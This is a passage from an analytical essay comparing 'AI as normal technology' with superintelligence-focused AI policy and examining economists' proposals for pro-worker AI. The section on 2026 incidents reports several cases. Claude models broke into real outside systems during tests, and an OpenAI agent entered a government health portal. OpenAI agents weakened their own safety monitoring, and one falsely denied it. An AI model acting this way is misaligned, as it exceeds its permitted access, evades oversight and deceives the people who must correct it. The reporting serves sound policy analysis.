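The policy dispute is mainly about whether to limit who can obtain powerful AI, a strategy called nonproliferation. The limits could include licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a general strategy because too many organisations know how to build capable models and training is getting cheaper. They also argue that if a few companies supplied everybody, a single flaw could affect all their customers at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

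Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong and to recover from it. If a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email, the model cannot determine whether it is for marketing or theft, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss the fraudster. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the fraud whoever wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

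In their May 2026 essay, they give three signs that a government measure is "extraordinary": it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that some restrictions can give a government more time. But they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and argue that the government must use those months to strengthen its defences.

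Several people who worry more about catastrophe than Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do still agree with them about nonproliferation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI misuse might kill millions but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a serious attempt to restrict access would be ineffective and would damage freedom. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that future AI may not be controllable, yet finds that the rules for arms control and nonproliferation were made for problems with fewer actors and more clearly separated technologies. RAND, the policy research organisation, adds that resilience is in a country's own interest, because the country keeps only the benefits of AI that remain after accidents and misuse.

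Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan openly describe the American federal government as poor at all of these. They blame this weakness for the appeal of emergency powers. Their comparison is therefore somewhat unfair, since it judges restrictions by how a government would actually enforce them, but resilience by what a better government might provide. A hospital that never receives the money for better security remains vulnerable, even if funding it would have been the wiser policy.

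### The two lists of priorities

For most risks, the two views lead to different first steps. The table draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's essays and on replies from the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a scenario, also published in April 2025, in which companies automate AI research and quickly reach superintelligence. The team says little about jobs, so the jobs entry and some of the tests are inferences from its forecast.

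| Risk | First steps if AI is a normal technology | First steps if superintelligence may be near | Steps that serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Fund monitoring and fail-safes; test products in realistic use; regulate each industry separately | Fund control methods as a stopgap; test models during training; regulate the leading AI companies | Incident reports; no AI in sole charge of critical systems |
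| Misuse | Fund defences for hospitals and power grids; have experts attempt attacks; screen orders for dangerous materials | Fund research on dangerous capabilities; test models before release; limit access to the strongest | Early warning; time for defenders to prepare |
| Misalignment | Fund ways to detect deception; try AI on minor tasks before important ones; require oversight where errors are costly | Fund alignment research; test whether models hide their aims; regulate the automation of AI research | Alignment research; outside audits |
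| Job loss | Fund training and safety nets; measure how much people use AI at work; protect working conditions | Fund planning for an economy where AI can learn the new jobs too; test how far AI can do whole jobs; settle who receives the income | Better data on AI at work |
| Concentration of power | Fund open models; track competition; keep several regulators | Fund government expertise; check for secret leaps in capability; negotiate limits between countries | Transparency; protection for whistleblowers |

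Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative danger, and think inequality, job losses and concentrated power matter more. But if superintelligence is near, misalignment comes first, because an AI that nobody can control would make every other policy irrelevant.

The two lists conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that guarding against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while guarding against ordinary abuses of power means spreading it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, calls this a straw man. The group would regulate large companies first and leave open models alone, since it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open models do. But if open models are only a few months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, this approach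 postpones the conflict by only a few months.

They also dispute where research money goes now. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for questions such as how criminals actually use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI, which covers matters such as bias and privacy, and estimates that all companies together employ about 125 people to prevent catastrophic misalignment. The second figure is a rough projection from 2022, but there would still be a gap if it were off by a sizeable amount. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as safety research.

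### The reply from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project mainly objects to the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology". Its members expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable of things that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it cannot do. The rest of their reply covers what they think would still be wrong with the essay if progress were slower.

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures count people who use AI at all, so they don't contradict the low share of working hours spent using it. But there is a gap in the plan to regulate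 uses, because a doctor who privately asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is using AI for a consequential decision without the hospital's approval or a regulator's knowledge.

The AI Futures Project adds that the speed of the wider economy hardly matters if AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI quickly. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it, and in the project's scenario, their adoption starts the intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI because it needs separate study. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out one of the most likely reasons for governments to deploy AI in haste.

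The two groups also disagree about the limits of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to think today's best people have reached them. Forecasting has kept improving since the 1980s, first because unusually good forecasters were discovered and then because better ways were found to combine their estimates. The project's members admit, however, that the limit for forecasting could be almost anywhere, including at the current human level.

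The AI Futures Project compares controlling a superintelligence to defending against a hostile intelligence service. A good password stops an ordinary thief, but a spy agency must also make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy, and alignment corresponds to that second precaution. The comparison works only if AI becomes that formidable. The AI Futures Project also wants strong controls on weaker systems, partly to gain time for alignment research.

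The last major dispute is about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero, and they think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic on similar grounds. The example shows that a poorly measured risk can be real, but not how much a government should give up to avoid one. Screening DNA orders is worth doing at almost any probability of an attack. Halting the training of new models would require giving up far more, so whether it is worth doing depends more on the probability of catastrophe.

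### What both groups signed

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points of agreement. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the authors together and wrote the first draft.

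The three *AI 2027* authors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory cannot produce it alone, because the AI would have to learn from slow contact with the real world.

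A government could act on the points both groups agree on without deciding who is right about superintelligence. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. Both want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that understand the technology.

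Some of the shared forecasts already look outdated. The joint statement said that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Six months later, in a post on the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task, although they criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. That prompt was thousands of lines long. The statement also said that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts, OpenAI's model did so in October 2026. The *AI 2027* team had also signed both forecasts, so both the sceptics and the supposed optimists about speed underestimated progress.

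### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that is on neither list. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, even if AI never advances suddenly and no system tries to take over.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has good reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax instead, the government can neglect everyone else without losing much revenue. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent it.

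Keeping people formally in charge doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on firms to retain human control because it is good business. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to give up that control, since a firm that replaces its managers with better and cheaper AI will beat one that keeps them. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliable AI becomes, because human checking is worth less to a firm when the AI makes fewer mistakes.

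Narayanan and Kapoor worry about slow damage to institutions, including weaker democracy and a declining free press, but consider it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Kulveit and colleagues think it could. A critic in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. This is a real gap, because voters and governments who noticed the loss could slow AI down. But they would have to act while they still had enough influence, and a gradual loss gives them no obvious moment to do so.

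The remedies for gradual loss of control are closer to the normal-technology list than to the superintelligence list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many agents interacting, and concludes that most protection must come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's economic needs. Kulveit and colleagues would go further than Narayanan and Kapoor, with international coordination, comprehensive regulation and deliberate efforts to strengthen human influence.

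### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the claim that agents would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusted them with important ones. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

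Both sides can cite these incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of minimum access would have prevented the break-ins, since the models didn't need an internet connection. But Anthropic evidently intended to follow this rule too, and failed to because of an ordinary mistake. After that, only the models' own judgement could keep them out of other people's computers, which is the situation alignment researchers worry about. The incidents also weaken the idea that testing is a safe step before use, because the tests caused the harm.

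OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026). *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June and the government did not hear of it until September. Prompt incident reporting is on both lists of safety priorities, and with it the government would have known three months earlier. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) names another case, a security incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, among the events that made safety dominate public debate about AI that September.

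Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are the most relevant to the normal-technology plan. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan relies on monitoring to keep capability from turning into power, and these agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring without being superintelligent. Engineers could put the monitoring where an agent cannot reach it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of deception as "a mere engineering problem". None of the published cases comes near a takeover, but they support the joint statement's position that developers need both alignment and controls because either can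 fail.

### Adoption, and what the authors say now

The economic forecast has held up better this year. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson noted that growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. He accepts the economic forecast but thinks the dangers are abnormal. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

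These observations fit the essay, but they do little to decide between it and *AI 2027*. Both groups had agreed that most people would still have jobs until strong AGI arrived, so both expected figures like Thompson's. The year's mathematical results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because their thesis is about what happens after a capability exists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had warned that readers drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

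Their emphasis has nonetheless shifted. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI would not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. The statements are compatible, since one is about controlling AI and the other about adapting to it, but a government that read only the first might have concluded that little action was needed. Some critics dislike the label, and the education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"* in November 2026.

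In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan qualified the whole "AI as normal technology" framework, saying it holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He ended the lecture with a vision of people and AI forming a "co-superintelligence". With the economist Gabriel Unger, he has since proposed research to steer AI towards augmenting workers.

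STABL plans to test for self-improvement by giving agents long, open-ended research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended research and tasks with answers that a computer can check, which would explain why AI can prove famous theorems and still write poor research papers. Two questions are too few to establish that, and the agents will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

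## Proposals to steer AI away from automation

Unger and Narayanan's plan to steer AI towards augmenting workers draws on an argument economists were already making. These economists want AI to keep improving, but they think companies use too much of the improvement to replace people. To make this case, they have to explain why firms would pass up profitable ways to help workers, and how anyone could tell in advance which uses of AI will help them.

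### The Turing Trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote the best-known version of the argument, *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks many researchers and executives have made imitating people their goal ever since, and he objects to that goal for two reasons.

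One argument against automation is that imitating human work creates too little value. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and as many clay pots, tunics and horse-drawn carts as they wanted. But they would still have been much poorer and sicker than people are today, because most progress since then has come from things no Greek worker could have made at any price.

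Brynjolfsson also objects that automation can weaken workers' power. An employer who needs a worker's skill has to share some of the gain from a new machine. If the machine can run without the worker, its owner can keep the gain, and workers who lose their bargaining power may lose political influence too. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power have no way out. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe relies on much the same mechanism.

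The objection about value has weakened since 2022, because AI can now prove new theorems, which goes beyond copying existing work. A superintelligence could presumably invent the next century's medicines as well as do the work people already do. That would strengthen the objection about power, because people would have even less to bargain with.

Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives for automation are excessive, though he doesn't oppose automation itself. Engineers can copy an existing job more easily than invent a new one, and managers can replace a person with a machine without redesigning the business. The United States also taxes wages more heavily than capital income.

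### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is a stricter test than augmentation. A tool can help people work faster and still fail it, because pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. The gap exists mainly because almost any adult can learn to be a guard within three days, while controllers train for years.

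Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the test with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who had median pay of $79,000 in 2024:

- The Automator watches through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and tells an untrained person what to do. Airlines no longer need trained mechanics, so the pay falls, even if they hire more people.
- The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, test data and notes. It suggests further tests and repairs, fills in the safety paperwork and sets practice cases. Mechanics can take on harder problems, but beginners also catch up with experienced colleagues sooner and compete with them.
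- Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anybody does that work yet, so the mechanics who retrain gain without undercutting anyone.

The economists consider only Liftoff "unequivocally" pro-worker, and they admit that such cases may be rare. They also expect its first trainees to be unhappy when a later version trains their rivals faster. All three tools could run on the same AI model, but they differ in what the airline still needs a person to know.

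### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues generalise from these examples to five kinds of technological change. Most of their illustrations come from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
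| Capital-augmenting: makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating: gives workers' tasks to machines | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating: requires people to do something new | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

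A better cable stripper can help or hurt electricians, depending on prices. It lets an electrician install more cable in a day, but if the price of installation falls faster than output rises, the electrician earns less. The oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds, which once required someone to draw the blood, someone to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician's work becomes more valuable, but the others may lose some of their work. Fibre-optic networks gave electricians skills to learn that nobody had needed before.

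The claim that new tasks are unambiguously good for workers is partly true by definition, because badly paid work hardly counts as a new task. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and most paid little. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as closer to "more work" than "new work", because plenty of people already had the skills or could quickly acquire them.

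The historical evidence is more persuasive. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the workers who lose old tasks often don't get the new ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more education.

### Ten tasks

A small calculation shows why these economists consider new tasks so important. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, customers spend the same amount on each, and the money for each task goes to the worker who does it or the owner of the machine that does it.

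| Stage | Human tasks | Machine tasks | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Machines take three tasks | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| People gain two new tasks | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Machines take the two new tasks as well | 7 | 5 | 58% |

New tasks restore labour's share slowly. Automating each of the first three tasks lowered it by ten percentage points, while the two new tasks together raise it by only five. If labour's share is *s*, offsetting the automation of one more task requires 1/(1 − *s*) new human tasks, or more than three when the share is 70 per cent.

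The last row of the table shows the main difficulty for the approach. New tasks help workers only if people do them, and nothing in the model guarantees that. When builders started installing fibre-optic cable, no machine could learn the job, so electricians did. If an AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person and do it for less, inventing jobs will reduce labour's share.

Above all, the calculation leaves out lower prices and higher output. If total output rose by 43 per cent, workers as a group would be no worse off with 70 per cent of it, because 70 per cent of 143 is about 100. With equal spending on every task, output would rise by that much if the three automated tasks became about 70 per cent cheaper. Workers would be worse off on average if prices fell by less and better off if they fell by more, even though their share would be the same. The calculation also leaves out differences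 in pay between tasks and the possibility that workers own some of the machines.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030, with AI leaving some tasks unchanged, augmenting or automating others, and creating new ones. In scenarios with growth up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. When growth is faster than any in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer even though society is far richer. The main question in that case is who receives the income, and creating new tasks is only one way to share it.

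Labour's share of American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent between 1981 and 2016, and its share of national income fell from 58 to 52 per cent. But automation doesn't always reduce labour's share in the long run. Rich countries use more machines than poor ones, and their workers receive a larger share of income. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this larger share mainly to new tasks.

### Why firms might automate too much

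The best explanation Acemoglu and colleagues give for why firms would pass up productive ways to help workers is that owners can gain from automation that makes the business less productive. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year, of which specialised workers get $40 million because the firm can't easily replace them. A machine makes a slightly worse product that earns $90 million, but the remaining workers get only $20 million. The owners' income rises from $60 million to $70 million, although the firm produces less value. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive to automate.

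Developers favor automation partly because they build what customers ask for, and many customers want to cut costs. Large AI companies already know how to sell automation, and start-ups design products that those companies might buy. Workers may also resist tools that require new skills and habits. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an "ideological vision" in computer science that treats AGI as the highest goal.

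The conflict over pay is a stronger explanation than ideology. It is a real market failure, because it can persist even if everyone understands it. If ideology were the problem, an investor who thought AI companies were neglecting a profitable product could fund a competitor. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has authoritative figures on how much investment goes into automation. They rely on anecdotes and what they call an "informal assessment".

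A simpler explanation is that firms expect better AI to make today's collaborative tools obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that AGI is distant, and that firms would be foolish to treat its arrival as certain. They add that a tool that replaces an expert must be almost flawless, while one that assists an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even if it is imperfect. This second argument is weaker now than in February 2026 for work that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. It still applies to a lawyer's brief or a kitchen renovation, which no program can check for errors.

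### Nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for American policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports the people who work there.
2. Bring AI experts into government to advise agencies and regulators.
3. Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
4. Run prize competitions, so that officials don't have to choose the best design beforehand.
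5. Tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than investment in equipment and software.
6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies, to leave room for other business models.
7. Give workers a say in how employers use AI, including for surveillance.
8. Give workers and creators more control over expertise that companies use to train AI.
9. Loosen licensing rules that stop people such as nurse practitioners from doing more advanced work with AI's help.

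The government has the most influence as a customer. Public insurance pays 43 per cent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and governments pay 92 per cent of the cost of schools. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that did not, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that the government can spread a technology quickly, but officials may not know which technology would make a nurse's expertise more valuable.

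Equal taxes avoid this problem because firms would choose without a tax advantage for replacing people. The licensing proposal fits the paper's definition least well. Letting nurses do work that only doctors may do now is expertise-levelling, which Acemoglu and colleagues mark as ambiguous in their table. The proposal may still be a good idea, since patients could get cheaper care.

### Can anyone recognise pro-worker AI?

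The economist Joshua Gans thinks "pro-worker AI" has no usable definition. Expanding people's capabilities makes a skill more common, but expertise usually has to be scarce to become more valuable, so the definition's two goals conflict. His best example is education. When few people could read, those who could benefited greatly, and universal schooling removed their advantage. By Acemoglu and colleagues' criteria, schools are therefore only ambiguously pro-worker, even though nobody concludes that they are bad for workers.

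Gans also argues that nobody can sort tools in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a program they are helping to develop, which would identify each pupil's difficulties and suggest lesson plans to the teacher. They think it might make teachers more effective and lead schools to hire more of them. Gans hopes so too, but says it might equally allow less skilled people to teach. He would start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He considers the nine policies a "laundry list" with no clear connection to such a failure.

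Some of the paper supports his view. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work and checks the results, with the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the difference is "intention". They can't predict whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant to control them instead.

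Even in hindsight, it isn't always clear whether a technology was pro-worker. According to an endnote in the paper, the United States had about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, after apps such as Uber had made local knowledge unnecessary. (The main text gives the increase as around 60 per cent, but these figures imply 170 per cent.) Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average. Established drivers lost, and Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker. Newcomers might disagree, since many took the work because they preferred it to their alternatives.

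Acemoglu and colleagues can answer part of the criticism. They never say that an ambiguous technology is bad, and they list several benefits of expertise-levelling. They also point out that firms may automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, which can reduce total output and so looks like a market failure in Gans's sense. Equal taxes and stronger competition don't require anyone to classify a tool. Gans's objection remains strong against grants and public purchasing, because an official would have to decide which applicants are building pro-worker AI.

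### What usage data show

The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks use of the company's Claude models, has some of the most detailed data on whether people use AI to automate tasks or to augment their own work. In a 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business uses through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software call the model, were for automation. On Claude.ai, where people type their requests, the figure was about 50 per cent.

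These numbers depend on how Anthropic defines automation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user contributes little or nothing after handing over the task. That includes a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", and a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. Claude does much of the sorting. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts and used its answers as the data.

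The June edition rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, the programming agent, average 0.37 points higher than other conversations. About two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even when the work is of the same kind. For example, a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion in the ordinary chat products and a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap is smaller but still present when both use the same model, so product design seems to affect how people divide the work, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer AI through design.

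Conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations involve more human effort. In conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations, Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn as in those from the lowest-paid third, and users take 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. That may be right, but the number of turns doesn't show whether employers will need as many people next year.

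Anthropic linked the usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. The people who automated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. About 57 per cent of respondents thought AI had made their skills more valuable, which is close to what Acemoglu and colleagues want to know. But people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it, and people who are doing well may be more willing to answer the survey. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Respondents worried more about others' jobs than their own. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent.

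A more basic limit of the Index for this debate is that it classifies conversations, while Acemoglu and colleagues classify effects on the labour market. On its web page, Anthropic explains augmentation as a preference for collaborating with Claude and automation as a preference for delegating to it. If an architect delegates her paperwork to Claude and takes on harder buildings, the Index counts this as automation, though her expertise may have become more valuable. It counts a clerk's work with Claude on every letter as augmentation, even if the firm then needs half as many clerks. The Index also covers only one company's customers.

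### Agents that show their work

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, published in October 2026, Unger and Narayanan treat the problem as one of engineering. They accept that automation is sometimes good but reject the idea that AI inherently tends towards it. They argue that designing AI for collaboration requires solving technical problems that developers of autonomous systems tend to ignore.

The most important proposal is to build "white-box" agents, whose sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties people can inspect and change. Most current agents are "black boxes" that developers judge by the finished product. Unger and Narayanan trace this partly to the training data. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, with no record of the sketches and revisions, might produce a convincing painting in the same style but couldn't show a painter the steps. Software is an exception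 because programmers have published huge numbers of projects with a record of every change, while law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable.

Unger and Narayanan imagine a world in which open-source software never existed and developers trained coding agents to produce finished programs in the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Programmers could use these programs but couldn't read or alter them. Unger and Narayanan think such agents would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities, and that people in most other professions are about to get similar agents.

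The example only partly supports them. Programmers can read what their agents write, yet Claude Code is where users delegate most. Visible steps make collaboration possible, but a programmer in a hurry may not look at them. Inspecting them may also help less than expected. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

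To build white-box agents for lawyers or doctors, developers need records of how lawyers and doctors work. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that these records are just as useful for replacing these professionals. They describe a "quiet gold rush" for such data, led by specialised firms such as Mercor, and accuse Meta of studying its own employees to replace them. This makes the eighth of Acemoglu and colleagues' policies more relevant to the agenda than it first appears. Workers who controlled the records of their own work could supply them for building white-box agents and refuse to supply them for automation, or at least charge for them.

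Unger and Narayanan also pose speed as a problem for researchers. If a colleague left the room for twenty minutes after every question, you could at best delegate to them, not have a conversation. Licklider wanted computers that answered at once for the same reason. But models often do better when they spend longer on a problem, so an agent fast enough to talk to may be less capable than a slower one. A designer could have a fast agent discuss the plan with the person and a slower one carry it out, but the person would then have no part in much of the work.

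For some tasks, the person is already slower than the AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. They have started building tools to monitor the agents instead, which the company calls "meta-work". Faster agents would add to the reading unless they also wrote less.

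### What researchers measure

Unger and Narayanan say that too much AI research is devoted to automating all human labour. They cite *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the field is "fixated" on agents that complete tasks alone. Wang and colleagues point to increasingly hard benchmarks and to training methods that reward an agent for passing tests without help. They don't count the papers or funding devoted to automation, so the claim about proportions rests on their reading of the field. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) gives a similar account, citing an earlier finding that most research systems aim for maximum automation and leave people only the job of stating the problem.

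Wang and colleagues provide figures only on the quality of agents' work. They examined agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real Python software problems that human programmers have also solved, and included only solutions that passed every test. For each model, more than 15 per cent of these were over one and a half times as long as the human version, which makes them harder to review. Two AI judges also compared what the programs did. Both judges found a difference from the human version in 57 per cent of the solutions, and such differences were more common with newer models.

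A solution that differs from the human version is not necessarily wrong, because the original request may have allowed several solutions. The judges were also small models told to treat the human version as correct. Even so, the result shows that solutions which pass the tests often involve decisions a user might have wanted to make, which is an argument for consulting the user.

Wang and colleagues want researchers to measure four other things:

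- Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a request matches what the user meant.
- Steerability is how well it responds when the user intervenes partway through.
- Verifiability is how often a person's judgement of the output agrees with the correct judgement.
- Adaptability is how much it improves over repeated sessions, for instance by remembering a programmer's preferences.

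The measure of verifiability has to count the errors a reviewer catches separately from the good work she wrongly rejects, as in the earlier arithmetic about checking. Otherwise, if an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and she approves all of them without looking, her judgements count as 90 per cent correct, although she has caught no errors.

Testing any of this requires people, who are slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues propose simulated users, but current ones are too cooperative and too similar, whereas real users leave things unsaid and change their minds. Wang and colleagues also want agents to present evidence that suits the task, for example by showing a website as it will appear in a browser instead of a list of code changes.

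Wang and colleagues argue that the research will remain relevant even if AI soon writes software without help, because somebody must still decide what the software is for, and many of those decisions depend on taste or on facts only one person knows. They also disagree with people who would improve capability first and add a good interface later, arguing that ChatGPT became useful because OpenAI had trained human preferences into the model itself.

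They are less sure where their own proposals lead. Data on how people correct agents could make the agents better partners, or it could train them to work without correction, in which case users would until then be teaching their replacements. "The truth is, we don't know," they write. They believe people will remain necessary for accountability and for judgement in new situations, but they offer this as an opinion.

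### Leaving it to the market

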